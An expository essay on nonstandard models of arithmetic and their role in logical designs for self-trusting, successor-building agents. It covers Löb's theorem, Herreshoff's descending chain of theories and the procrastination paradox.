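# Nonstandard Models of Arithmetic in Designs for Agents That Trust Themselves

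## Standard numbers, nonstandard numbers and the limits of self-trust

A nonstandard model of arithmetic is a structure that satisfies the usual axioms for the counting numbers but also contains elements larger than every counting number. The logician Thoralf Skolem constructed the first such models in 1934, and for most of their history they interested only logicians. Since about 2013 they have also appeared in work on machines that rewrite their own programs or build their successors. This work is part of agent theory, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers.

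A machine that builds a successor needs some reason to rely on the successor's reasoning. Even if both reason by formal proof from the same axioms, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the first machine from justifying this reliance by its trust in those axioms. Researchers have proposed several ways around this obstacle, and nonstandard numbers appear repeatedly in them. Some use theories that are false of the ordinary numbers, another uses a number that may never be specified, and another uses probabilities that differ from their reported values by infinitesimals. Anyone who wants to build one of these agents has to ask what it would do if it acted on theorems that are false of the ordinary numbers, a question logicians never had to ask.

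### Peano arithmetic and coded proofs

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the usual first-order theory of the natural numbers. "First-order" means that its variables range over individual numbers, not sets of numbers. A few axioms govern zero, the successor operation (adding one), addition and multiplication. The rest are instances of induction. For every formula φ(x), PA has the axiom that if φ holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. There are infinitely many of these axioms, one per formula, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes that a mechanical procedure can check whether a given sentence is one of them.

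Arithmetic can describe its own proofs because checking a proof is mechanical. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed how to assign a number to each symbol, each string of symbols and each finite list of strings. A proof is a finite list in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so every proof has a code number. The relation "x codes a proof of the sentence with code y", written Prf(x, y), is therefore a relation between numbers that a computer can test by calculation. A sentence φ is provable when some number x codes a proof of it, and logicians write □φ for the claim that such a number exists.

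A theory is consistent if it has no proof of a contradiction such as 0 = 1. It is true of the standard numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) if everything it proves holds of them. Any theory that is true of the standard numbers is consistent, since no contradiction holds of them. Some of the agent designs use theories that are consistent but not true of the standard numbers.

### Numbers above every numeral

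We can build a nonstandard model of PA by adding a new constant c to its language and adding the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. The standard numbers satisfy any finite set of axioms from the enlarged theory if c stands for a number larger than all those the set mentions. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it has one. (The idea is that a proof of a contradiction has finitely many lines, so the contradiction would already follow from some finite part.) Some structure therefore satisfies all of PA and contains an element c above every standard number.

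MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonstandard Models of True Arithmetic* applies the same argument to a much stronger theory, the set of all first-order sentences true of the standard numbers. This theory also has nonstandard models, so adding more first-order axioms to Peano arithmetic will not rule them out.

The nonstandard elements all come after the standard ones, because PA proves, for each standard n, that anything below n + 1 is one of 0, 1, …, n. Each nonstandard element has an immediate successor and an immediate predecessor, so it belongs to a block ordered like the integers. If c is nonstandard, c + c lies in a later block, because it exceeds c + n for every standard n, and half of c, rounded down if necessary, lies in an earlier one. Between any two blocks there is another. A countable nonstandard model thus consists of the standard numbers followed by copies of the integers, with the copies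 ordered like the rational numbers.

Second-order logic, which allows quantification over arbitrary collections of numbers, excludes the extra blocks. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, an essay in dialogue form, explains why. Under the second-order induction axiom, any collection that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members contains every number. The standard numbers form such a collection, so there are no other numbers. This result is of little use to an agent that works by searching for proofs, because no mechanical proof system captures all the consequences of the axiom.

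The same essay gives an example about programs. A program that runs forever is still running at every standard step. But a nonstandard model may contain a nonstandard step at which the program halts, and if that model satisfies PA, then PA cannot prove that the program runs forever. If a program halts at a standard step, say step 97, PA can prove that it halts, because every model contains 97 and PA can trace the computation that far.

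No physical machine reaches a nonstandard step. A program also could not fully simulate a nonstandard model of PA. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that neither addition nor multiplication is computable in any countable nonstandard model.

### PA plus "PA is inconsistent"

The halting example depends on the form of the sentence. A Π1 sentence states that every number passes some mechanical check, so one counterexample refutes it. For example, "the equation x² + y² = 3 has no solution in whole numbers" is Π1. A Σ1 sentence states that some number passes a mechanical check, and the usual example is "this program halts".

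PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, because a number that passes the check, together with the calculation showing that it passes, amounts to a proof. A consistent extension of PA therefore never proves a false Π1 sentence. Such a sentence has a counterexample that PA can verify, so an extension that also proved the sentence would be inconsistent. But a consistent extension can prove a false Σ1 sentence, such as one stating that a program halts when it actually runs forever.

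The consistency of PA can be expressed as a Π1 sentence, written Con(PA), which states that no number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory with mechanically checkable axioms and enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency statement. PA has such axioms and enough arithmetic, so if it is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA).

Adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA as an axiom gives a new theory, PA*. If PA is consistent, the new axiom is false, but PA* is still consistent. If PA* were inconsistent, PA would refute the new axiom and so prove Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out.

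Since PA* is consistent, it has a model, and in that model some element p satisfies Prf(p, "0 = 1"). For each standard number 0, 1, 2 and so on, PA proves by direct calculation that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1, so p must be nonstandard. Inside the model, p meets the definition of a proof, because it codes a list in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. But its size is nonstandard, so nobody could write it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same analysis of models in which Gödel's unprovable sentence is false.

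PA* proves its own inconsistency, because any PA proof of 0 = 1 would also be a PA* proof. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* notes that, conversely, an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency, since it proves everything. What a theory proves about its own consistency is therefore weak evidence of whether it is consistent.

PA* is also ω-inconsistent. A theory is ω-inconsistent when there is a property that it proves each standard number has, and it also proves that some number lacks that property. For each standard number, PA* proves that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but it also proves that some number does. The standard numbers cannot be a model of any such theory.

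Some ω-inconsistent theories prove no falsehoods about ordinary arithmetic. PA with the constant c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1 and so on is ω-inconsistent, since it proves that c differs from each standard number and also that some number equals c. Yet it is arithmetically sound, meaning that it proves no purely arithmetical sentence that is false of the standard numbers. Any proof in it uses only finitely many axioms, and the standard numbers satisfy those axioms under a suitable choice of c, so any conclusion that does not mention c is true. An agent reasoning in PA with c would therefore never accept that a program halts when it does not, as an agent reasoning in PA* could, even though both theories have only nonstandard models.

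### Löb's theorem

Con(PA) belongs to a larger family of sentences. For a theory T, with □φ now meaning that T proves φ, the soundness schema is the collection of axioms

□φ → φ,

one for each formula φ. Where φ contains a variable, the axiom covers all its values at once. With 0 = 1 in place of φ, the axiom amounts to the consistency of T. The schema needs infinitely many axioms because no formula of arithmetic defines truth for arithmetic, and so no single sentence can express that everything T proves is true.

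Löb's theorem states that if a theory T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. Even a strong theory therefore proves only those instances of its own schema whose conclusions it can prove anyway. Leon Henkin had asked in 1952 whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable, and Löb showed that it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb credited the general theorem to the paper's anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.

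The proof uses three facts about provability, which hold for PA and for stronger theories of the usual kind:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given proofs of φ → ψ and of φ, join them and add one line.
- T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first fact carried out inside T, and by the estimate in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* the full argument takes about a dozen tedious pages.

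It also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma, which gives sentences that are provably equivalent to statements about their own code numbers. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S for which T proves S ↔ (□S → φ).
2. The left-to-right half is a theorem of T, so the first two facts give □S → (□□S → □φ).
3. The third fact gives □S → □□S. Together with step 2, this yields □S → □φ.
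4. By the assumption, □φ → φ. Hence □S → φ.
5. The formula in step 4 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in step 1, so T proves S.
6. By the first fact, T proves □S.
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves φ.

Löb's argument has the same structure as Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" appears to prove that Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument replaces truth with provability, which turns the paradox into a theorem. Gödel's second theorem is a special case, because if T proves its own consistency, it proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1.

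If T does not prove φ, then by Löb's theorem it does not prove □φ → φ either, so T has a model in which □φ holds and φ fails. That model contains a "proof" of φ, and since φ has no real proof, a nonstandard number must code it. T cannot infer φ from "there is a proof of φ" because its axioms do not exclude proofs of nonstandard size. A reader who has an actual proof can avoid this difficulty by checking each line, but a parent agent reasoning about its child knows only that a proof exists.

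### An agent that acts only on proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned this into a problem about agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). In their terminology, an agent tiles if it will approve a successor built on the same design, which can approve another in turn, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The *Tiling Agents* glossary entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the early discussion, describes this as a problem of how the first agent can trust later ones to keep goals similar to its own.

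Their agent has a goal G and a theory T, and it performs an action b only if it finds a proof in T that b leads to G. It may also do nothing, so let G include the case where nothing important happens. Suppose that this agent, the parent, considers building a child with the same goal and theory. Building the child is an action, so the parent needs a proof that it leads to G. Let b now stand for "the child performs b". If the child exists, the parent would have to reason as follows.

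1. For every action b open to the child, b → □(b → G). The parent establishes this by reading the child's program, which performs an action only after finding a proof.
2. □(b → G) → (b → G).
3. Therefore b → G, for every action b.

The parent needs the soundness schema for its child's theory to prove line 2. Parent and child both reason in T, and by Löb's theorem T proves line 2 only if it already proves b → G. The parent would therefore have to show for itself that every option on the child's list leads to the goal, so the child's own checking would contribute nothing and the parent would have no use for a child cleverer than itself. This failure is called the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a parent to be able to approve a child without predicting its particular actions, by verifying only the rule the child uses to choose them, which they called the Vingean principle.

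The parent performs b as soon as it has a proof that b leads to G, and its program does not also require a proof that T is sound. The obstacle appears only when the parent has to prove something about an agent that follows the same rule, including its own later self. A pocket calculator changes its memory with every keystroke but does not have this problem, because it never has to justify its own future operation.

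Yudkowsky conceded in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the paper, that the paper's content was very far from how a realistic AI would work. First-order logic is a poor fit for most environments outside a computer chip, and the paper did not solve the problem for agents that reason with probabilities or for agents with limited computing power. He defended the work by analogy with chess. A description of a perfect player with unlimited computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but someone who cannot give even that description is confused about the game. The paper was meant to show a difficulty in its simplest form, so that people could say precisely what remained unsolved.

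One commenter under the post argued that there were so many unrelated ways to model a future AI, perhaps ten billion, that work on any one of them would probably prove irrelevant, and asked why not study the Chinese economy as a self-improving system instead. The reply in the thread was that a first formalisation is useful because it shows exactly which properties it lacks. That seems right as a defence of the logic, but it does little to answer the doubt about practical relevance, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that the chess analogy might not carry over.

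Proof was chosen as the standard because an independent chance of disaster at each self-modification adds up over many modifications. Statistical testing leaves such a chance, but Yudkowsky argued that proofs do not, provided that the axioms are true. A design that uses a theory like PA*, which is consistent but false, does not meet this condition, so any safety its proofs offer must come from something other than the truth of the axioms.

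### Giving the child a weaker theory

Löb's theorem allows a stronger theory to prove the soundness schema of a weaker one, and this gives the simplest repair. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T, let T+2 be T+1 together with the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. If T is true of the standard numbers, then so are all of these theories, because a true theory proves only truths and so each new axiom is true.

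A parent that reasons in T+1 can use line 2 for a child that reasons in T. So a parent with T+3 can build a child with T+2, which can build a grandchild with T+1, which can build a great-grandchild with T. The great-grandchild has no soundness schema, so it cannot approve a successor.

Each descendant can also prove less mathematics than its parent. T+1 proves that T is consistent, but T does not. Goodstein's theorem, from 1944, is a less artificial example. The theorem is that certain sequences of whole numbers, which typically grow enormously at first, all eventually reach 0. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove it. PA does prove each case, meaning the sequence for a single starting number, and it proves that it can do so. PA+1 can therefore infer "every case holds" from "PA proves every case", and so prove Goodstein's theorem. A parent that reasons in PA+1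 can prove a theorem that is beyond any child it builds to reason in PA.

A parent might try to start at an infinite level, since the levels continue past the finite ones. T+ω combines T+1, T+2 and so on, and T+(ω+1) adds the soundness schema for T+ω. The construction continues through larger ordinals, the numbers that set theorists use to count beyond the finite. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes a similar construction for set theory, with consistency statements in place of soundness schemas.

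But a parent at level ω cannot build a child at level ω, because T+ω does not contain its own soundness schema. It has to choose a finite level for the child. That level can be as large as the parent likes, but it must fall with each later generation. A parent at ω+1 gains only one more generation before a finite level must be chosen. Every child has a lower ordinal than its parent, and the ordinals are well-ordered, meaning that every nonempty collection of them has a least member, so no sequence of them can descend forever. Starting at an infinite level therefore removes any fixed limit on the number of successors, but the number is still finite.

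An agent that tiles indefinitely would need a different arrangement, such as an endless sequence of theories, each containing a soundness schema for the next. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper includes such a sequence that is consistent, but the theories in it prove something false.

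## An endless chain of trust that proves something false

The endless sequence of theories T–0, T–1, T–2 and so on in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper is Herreshoff's construction. Each theory contains the same base theory, here PA. A parent that reasons in T–0 builds a child that reasons in T–1, which builds a grandchild that reasons in T–2, and so on. The number counts the generations already past, so the chain never runs out, unlike the finite ladder T+3, T+2, T+1, T, where the number counts the generations still to come.

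Logicians had already studied such chains. Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, contrasted them with ascending chains such as T+1, T+2, T+3, which start from a theory we already accept and add trust in it. In a descending chain, each theory presumes that the next is reliable, and no bottom theory supports the rest. Visser studied these theories because they are, in his words, "thoroughly ungrounded".

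### The naive chain

In the simplest version, T–n consists of PA and the soundness schema for T–(n+1):

□ₙ₊₁φ → φ, for every formula φ.

Here □ₙ₊₁φ means that T–(n+1) proves φ. Each theory trusts the next, and none has an axiom expressing trust in itself, so the chain may seem to escape Löb's theorem.

A program can define all of these theories at once, even though the definition looks circular because the axioms of T–0 refer to T–1, whose axioms refer to T–2, with no last theory to start from. An axiom of T–0 only has to name T–1, and a program that lists T–1's axioms is enough for that. One program can list the axioms of T–n for any given n, and by the diagonal lemma those axioms can refer to the same program run on n + 1. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that the definition also has only one solution,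 in the sense that any two families of theories that provably satisfy it have the same theorems. The proof came out of a December 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked.

The naive chain is inconsistent. Any proof in T–0 uses axioms of PA and axioms expressing trust in T–1. Raising every index by one turns it into a proof in T–1 that uses trust in T–2. This argument can be formalized in T–0, so T–0 proves that if T–0 proves 0 = 1, then T–1 does too. Since T–0 trusts T–1, it also proves that if T–1 proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Together these show, within T–0, that if T–0 proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. T–0 therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

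Raising the indices needs care because the index in a fully written-out axiom is an ordinary number, and a proof might use a fact about 1 that is false of 2. Another argument uses Löb's theorem instead of raising the indices. Let I be the sentence "every theory in the chain is inconsistent".

1. Suppose that PA proves I. Every T–n contains PA, so every T–n proves that T–(n+1) is inconsistent.
2. Every T–n also proves that T–(n+1) is consistent, because one of its axioms is □ₙ₊₁(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.
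3. So every T–n is inconsistent, and I is true.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves that if PA proves I, then I. By Löb's theorem, PA proves I.
5. T–0 therefore proves that T–1 is inconsistent, and by step 2 it also proves that T–1 is consistent. The same happens at every other place in the chain.

Stiennon derives this result from the fact that only one chain satisfies the definition. A chain in which every theory is contradictory satisfies it. Each theory proves everything, so the theory that trusts it amounts to PA plus the claim that everything is true, which is also contradictory. The definition therefore picks out this chain.

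### Trust with a condition attached

In the argument from Löb's theorem, PA has to know that step 2 holds for every n. Herreshoff's repair takes that knowledge away. T–n now consists of PA and the axioms

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ), for every formula φ,

where ψ(n) states that the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF. ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard list of axioms for sets that is strong enough for most of ordinary mathematics. It is much stronger than PA. In particular, it proves that there is a set of natural numbers satisfying PA's axioms, and so that PA is consistent.

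A computer can check whether a given number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, as mathematicians generally believe, the answer is always no, and PA proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, one at a time. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, notes that a theory much weaker than PA is enough for each of these calculations. But the claim that ψ(n) holds for every n amounts to the consistency of ZF. PA cannot prove this, because ZF proves everything PA proves and cannot prove its own consistency.

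An agent that reasons in T–n can therefore establish the condition by checking ψ(n), and then trust T–(n+1). A parent that reasons in T–0 can check ψ(0) and approve a child that reasons in T–1 without predicting the child's particular actions. The child can then check ψ(1) and approve a grandchild that reasons in T–2 in the same way.

The later theories also stay above a fixed level of strength. Each T–n contains PA and trusts a theory that contains PA, so each T–n contains PA+1. Each T–n therefore trusts a theory that contains PA+1, so it contains PA+2, and so on for every finite level. Every descendant, however late, can therefore prove Goodstein's theorem.

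T–0 is still stronger than T–1, since it proves everything that T–1 proves and also that T–1 is consistent. T–1 is useful despite being weaker, because an agent that uses T–0 can approve a child that uses T–1 but not one that uses T–0.

The condition blocks the argument from Löb's theorem at step 2, which requires PA to prove that ψ(n) is provable for every n. If PA could prove this, it could also prove that if some n coded a contradiction in ZF, PA would be inconsistent, because a calculation would refute ψ(n) although ψ(n) was also provable. PA would thus prove that if PA is consistent, so is ZF. ZF could repeat this proof, and since ZF proves that PA is consistent, it would prove its own consistency.

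Some such gap in what PA can prove is unavoidable. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) cites a theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay about computable sequences of consistent theories that extend PA. Each theory in such a sequence may prove that the next one is consistent, but PA cannot prove that they all do.

Replacing ZF with PA in the condition would make the chain inconsistent again. ψ(n) would then state that n does not code a PA proof of a contradiction, and Grobner describes a procedure that produces a PA proof of this statement for any n. If n does not code a proof of a contradiction, the procedure writes out the calculation that shows this. If n does code one, PA proves everything, so the procedure derives the statement by adding a few lines to that proof. PA can prove that the procedure always succeeds, so it would also prove that every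 T–n trusts the next theory, which makes the chain inconsistent. With ZF in the condition, the procedure fails in the second case, because a contradiction in ZF need not give a contradiction in PA.

### Why the chain is consistent

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prove consistency by considering the first line that isn't true in a supposed proof of a contradiction. Since arithmetic cannot define its own truth, they add to the base theory a new symbol for "true", with axioms that give it the usual properties. The enlarged theory, U, proves that the axioms of PA are true and that the rules of logic lead only from truths to truths. The argument in U then goes as follows.

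1. Suppose that T–0 proves 0 = 1. The proof ends in a false line, so it has a first false line.
2. That line is not an axiom of PA, since those are true. It does not follow from earlier lines by a rule, since the earlier lines are true. So it must be one of the trust axioms, ψ(0) → (□₁φ → φ).
3. For this axiom to be false, ψ(0) must be true, T–1 must prove φ, and φ must be false.
4. T–1's proof of φ ends in a false line, so it has a first false line too. By the same reasoning ψ(1) is true, and T–2 proves something false.
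5. Continuing by induction, ψ(n) is true for every n, and so ZF is consistent.

So U proves that if T–0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent. Suppose T–0 really were inconsistent. U would prove that it is, since a proof of a contradiction can be checked line by line, and would therefore prove that ZF is consistent. But ZF proves every purely arithmetical theorem of U, so ZF would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So if ZF is consistent, T–0 is too. The later theories are then also consistent, since T–0 proves everything they prove.

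The 2013 paper also considers a ψ that fails beyond some number m. Suppose that ψ(n) holds up to n = 4 and fails from 5 onwards, and that PA can check this. The trust axioms of T–5 then have a false condition and add nothing, so T–5 is just PA. T–4 is PA+1, T–3 is PA+2, and T–0 is PA+5. The endless chain has become the finite ladder, and the agent with T–5 cannot approve a successor.

Herreshoff's chain would collapse in this way if ZF were inconsistent. If m were the smallest number coding a contradiction in ZF, T–m would be PA and T–0 would be PA+m. This gives a shorter consistency proof, which Łełyk and Walsh use in their version of Visser's chain. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* uses it for a related chain. ZF proves that, for every m, PA+m is consistent. So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then T–0 is consistent,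 or equivalently, that if T–0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent. The rest of the argument is as before, with ZF in place of U.

### The false theorem

The condition keeps the chain consistent only because T–0 never proves that ψ(n) holds for every n. In fact, T–0 proves that ψ(n) fails for some n. Let A be the sentence "ψ(n) holds for every n", and suppose we add A as an axiom to every theory in the chain.

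1. Each ψ(n) now follows from A by logic alone, and PA can see this for every n at once.
2. So T–n + A trusts T–(n+1) with no condition left to check. In particular, it proves that if T–(n+1) refutes A, then A is false.
3. But A is an axiom of T–n + A. So T–n + A proves that T–(n+1) does not refute A, which means that T–(n+1) + A is consistent.
4. Each enlarged theory therefore proves that the next enlarged theory is consistent, and PA can prove that they all do. The naive chain had the same property, and by the same argument from Löb's theorem the enlarged theories are all inconsistent.
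5. Since T–0 + A is inconsistent, T–0 proves that A is false. In other words, T–0 proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZF.

If ZF is consistent, this is a false Σ1 sentence. T–0 also proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, so like PA* (PA plus "PA is inconsistent") it is ω-inconsistent and has only nonstandard models. Unlike PA*, which has a false axiom, T–0 derives a falsehood from axioms that only express conditional trust. T–0 also correctly proves that PA is consistent.

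Both consistency proofs assume that ZF is consistent. So the designers think the agent's theory is consistent because they accept a claim that the agent rejects. If the agent were right about ZF, T–0 would be PA+m for some m. T–0 would then be true of the standard numbers, but the line of successors would be finite.

### What the agent would believe

A program can check each number in turn, starting from 0, and halt if it finds one that encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, this program runs forever, but an agent that reasons in T–0 believes that it will halt. If asked whether the program will halt within a million steps, or any other particular number of steps, the agent calculates and correctly answers no. The agent never has to retract a prediction, because it never predicts when the program will halt.

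The same belief undermines the agent's trust in set theory. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so the agent believes that ZF proves, for every possible action, that the action leads to the goal. A ZF proof that an action is safe would then be no evidence of safety to the agent. It would have no reason to trust a successor that reasoned in ZF, even though human mathematicians rely on ZF every day.

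The agent is also wrong about its descendants. It can prove that there is a smallest m for which ψ(m) fails, that T–m is no stronger than PA, and that T–0 is equivalent to PA+m. It therefore believes that its line of successors ends with a descendant that has only PA and cannot approve a child. But the descendant in generation 1,000 checks ψ(1000), finds that it holds, and approves a child with T–1001. That child also believes that the line will end at some later generation. An agent on the ordinary ladder, such as one with T+3, correctly expects its line to end.

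### The authors' defence, and why they rejected the design

In defence of the design, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered the argument that no physical situation would expose the agent's error without also correcting it. Anyone who watches the search program sees only finitely many steps, and the agent is right about all of them. If someone shows the agent a particular number and asks whether it codes a contradiction in ZF, the agent can calculate the answer. The number it wrongly believes in is larger than any number a physical process could present to it.

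They rejected the design anyway, because they did not want a real agent to believe that ZF is inconsistent or to reason in a theory with only nonstandard models. They offered the chain as a technical demonstration that agents could keep approving successors without their theories falling below a fixed level of strength. Fallenstein also considers the theories' unsoundness a defect, and built the related chain to avoid it.

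I think the rejection is right, because the defence covers the agent's predictions but not its decisions. A belief about whether a search will ever halt can change what an agent does today, such as whether it takes a bet, even if no later observation contradicts the belief. The chain also lacks the true axioms on which Yudkowsky's case for proof depended. Changing the condition ψ would not remove the problem, since a general theorem rules out any computable chain in which every theory is true and proves the soundness schema of the next.

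## The procrastination paradox and the theorem behind it

An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each time step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, an identical successor faces the same choice one step later. The agent reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that some later agent will. The agent trusts its successor's proofs, so it concludes that someone will press the button in either case and that waiting is safe. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

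In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares compared this failure to a person who always plans to do some piece of work later. They called it the procrastination paradox, after the title of a report that Yudkowsky wrote following the December 2013 workshop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that report in *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). In his report, Yudkowsky set out a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, who used the button to show that every chain of the kind Herreshoff had built must prove something false.

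### The theorem and its proof

Let T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on be a computable sequence of theories, each of which contains PA and proves the soundness schema for the next. The theorem states that none of these theories is true of the standard numbers, so any models they have are nonstandard.

For the proof, give agent i the theory Tᵢ. Let Press(i) be the sentence "agent i presses the button", and let Later(i) be the sentence "some agent after agent i presses the button". Agent i presses unless its theory proves that a later agent will:

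Press(i) ↔ Tᵢ does not prove Later(i).

The rule looks circular because Later(i) refers to agents that follow the same rule. But the diagonal lemma supplies a formula that satisfies the rule, just as it supplied the sentence S in the proof of Löb's theorem.

1. Reason in Tᵢ. By the rule, either agent i + 1 presses or Tᵢ₊₁ proves Later(i + 1).
2. If agent i + 1 presses, then some agent after agent i presses, so Later(i) holds.
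3. If Tᵢ₊₁ proves Later(i + 1), then Later(i + 1) is true, because Tᵢ proves the soundness schema for Tᵢ₊₁. Any agent after agent i + 1 also comes after agent i, so Later(i) holds again.
4. Tᵢ therefore proves Later(i), and this is so for every i.
5. Now step outside the theories. Every agent's theory proves that a later agent will press, so by the rule every agent waits. Later(i) is false for every i, and every theory in the sequence has proved a falsehood.

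The proof doesn't depend on how the theories come to trust one another, so it applies to Herreshoff's chain whatever condition ψ its designers choose, provided that each theory can prove its own instance of ψ. It also applies to the naive chain, but it is less informative there because those theories are inconsistent and so have no models.

### The claim that each agent takes on trust

Each theory in the proof uses only one instance of the soundness schema, in step 3:

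if Tᵢ₊₁ proves Later(i + 1), then Later(i + 1).

This instance is false because Tᵢ₊₁ proves Later(i + 1) but no later agent presses the button. A designer who wants true theories must therefore withhold at least this instance. How much trust that removes depends on the logical form of Later(i + 1).

If the agents can search through all possible proofs, Press(i) is a Π1 sentence, because it states that no number codes a proof of Later(i) in Tᵢ. Later(i) is then a Σ2 sentence, because it states that there is some number j for which every number passes a mechanical check. No program could follow this version of the rule, however, because an agent would have to check infinitely many candidate proofs before pressing.

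A program needs a time limit, so suppose that agent i checks only the candidate proofs up to some number f(i), and presses if none of them proves Later(i). Running agent i now settles whether it presses, so Later(i) is a Σ1 sentence. It states that a program that runs the agents in order from agent i + 1 will eventually reach one that presses. Trusting a successor's claims that programs halt may therefore already be too much. Later(i) is not a Π1 sentence with or without the time limit, so the proof does not apply to Fallenstein's related chain, in which each theory trusts the next only about Π1 sentences.

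The time-limited version needs an extra assumption, because agent i must find its proof before its time runs out. Step 1 of that proof requires Tᵢ to show that agent i + 1's search ends. If PA proves that f(i) exists for every i, this takes only a few lines. Otherwise Tᵢ may have to calculate f(i + 1), and the code number of a proof that writes out this calculation is larger than f(i + 1). Agent i would then need a higher limit than agent i + 1, which would need a higher limit than agent i + 2, and so on, which is impossible because whole numbers cannot decrease forever. So the proofs each theory uses to establish trust in the next must be short enough to fit under limits that PA can prove to exist. Herreshoff's chain meets this requirement, since the longest part of each proof is the calculation that checks ψ(n), whose length PA can bound.

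The requirement matters. In *Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis* (2018), Pakhomov and Walsh studied sequences in which each theory trusts the next only about sentences of a given form. Their base theory was elementary arithmetic, which is weaker than PA but strong enough for the button argument. They proved that a sequence cannot be computable if its first theory proves no false Σ2 sentences and each theory proves that the next has this property. For Σ1 sentences, they constructed a computable sequence that meets both conditions. If any theory in that sequence proves that a program halts, the program does halt, and each theory proves this about the next.

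Agents that used these theories with time limits of the required kind would not procrastinate forever. Each theory would still prove that a later agent will press. If every agent found this proof in time, nobody would press, and the theories would have proved a false Σ1 sentence, which they never do. So some agent must run out of time before finding the proof, and that agent presses. The same argument applies to the agents after it, so infinitely many agents press.

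The theories in Pakhomov and Walsh's sequence are still false of the standard numbers. The axiom added to each includes the claim that a certain fragment of PA proves a false Σ1 sentence, but that fragment proves no such sentence. Pakhomov and Walsh call such descending examples artificial, and it is hard to see why a designer would want an agent to believe this axiom. But the sequence shows that a theory can have false axioms and still be right whenever it proves that a program halts.

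Pakhomov and Walsh prove the result for Σ2 sentences without using agents or a button. They reason in elementary arithmetic with an added axiom D, which states that a sequence of the forbidden kind exists.

1. Take such a sequence and drop T₀. In the remaining sequence, each theory still proves that the next one proves no false Σ2 sentences.
2. This fact about the remaining sequence has the form "for every number there is a number that passes a check", because for every theory there is a proof. Its negation is therefore a false Σ2 sentence. T₀ proves no false Σ2 sentences, so T₀ is consistent with the fact.
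3. T₀ also proves that T₁ proves no false Σ2 sentences. Together with the fact in step 2, this implies D, with the shorter sequence as the example.
4. So D is consistent with elementary arithmetic.

Elementary arithmetic with D now proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it is inconsistent, so D is false. The button version is easier to picture and produces an explicit false sentence, but this version shows that the problem does not depend on the agents' peculiar rule for pressing the button.

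### Which sequences the theorem covers

Later(i) refers to all the agents after agent i at once, and each has its own theory. Writing Later(i) in the language of arithmetic therefore requires a single formula that expresses "theory number i proves φ" for every i. Yudkowsky's report did not state the assumption that such a formula exists. A commenter pointed out the assumption, and Fallenstein agreed that the proof needs it.

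A computable sequence always has such a formula, because arithmetic can describe the program that lists the theories. If no formula of arithmetic described the sequence, the agents would have no sentence Later(i) to prove. The button argument therefore leaves open whether a sequence that no formula describes could consist entirely of true theories.

This gap does not help a designer. If each agent's program determines its successor's program, anyone can list the theories by reading the first program, working out the second from it, and so on. The sequence is therefore computable, even if nobody has written down a general description of it.

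Pakhomov and Walsh also proved a result about a stronger kind of trust, for theories that can express claims about every set of natural numbers. There is no infinite sequence of such theories, definable or not, in which each theory proves only true claims of this kind and also proves that the next theory proves only true ones.

### The agent that presses at a nonstandard time

The theories in Herreshoff's chain are consistent if ZF is, so they have models, and in each of these models some agent presses the button. For example, T₀ proves Later(0), so any model of T₀ contains an element k for which Press(k) holds. But k cannot be 5, because T₅ proves Later(5), and PA can verify that proof and so prove that agent 5 waits. The same reasoning excludes every other standard number, so k must be nonstandard, which means that the agent presses the button only after every standard time step has passed.

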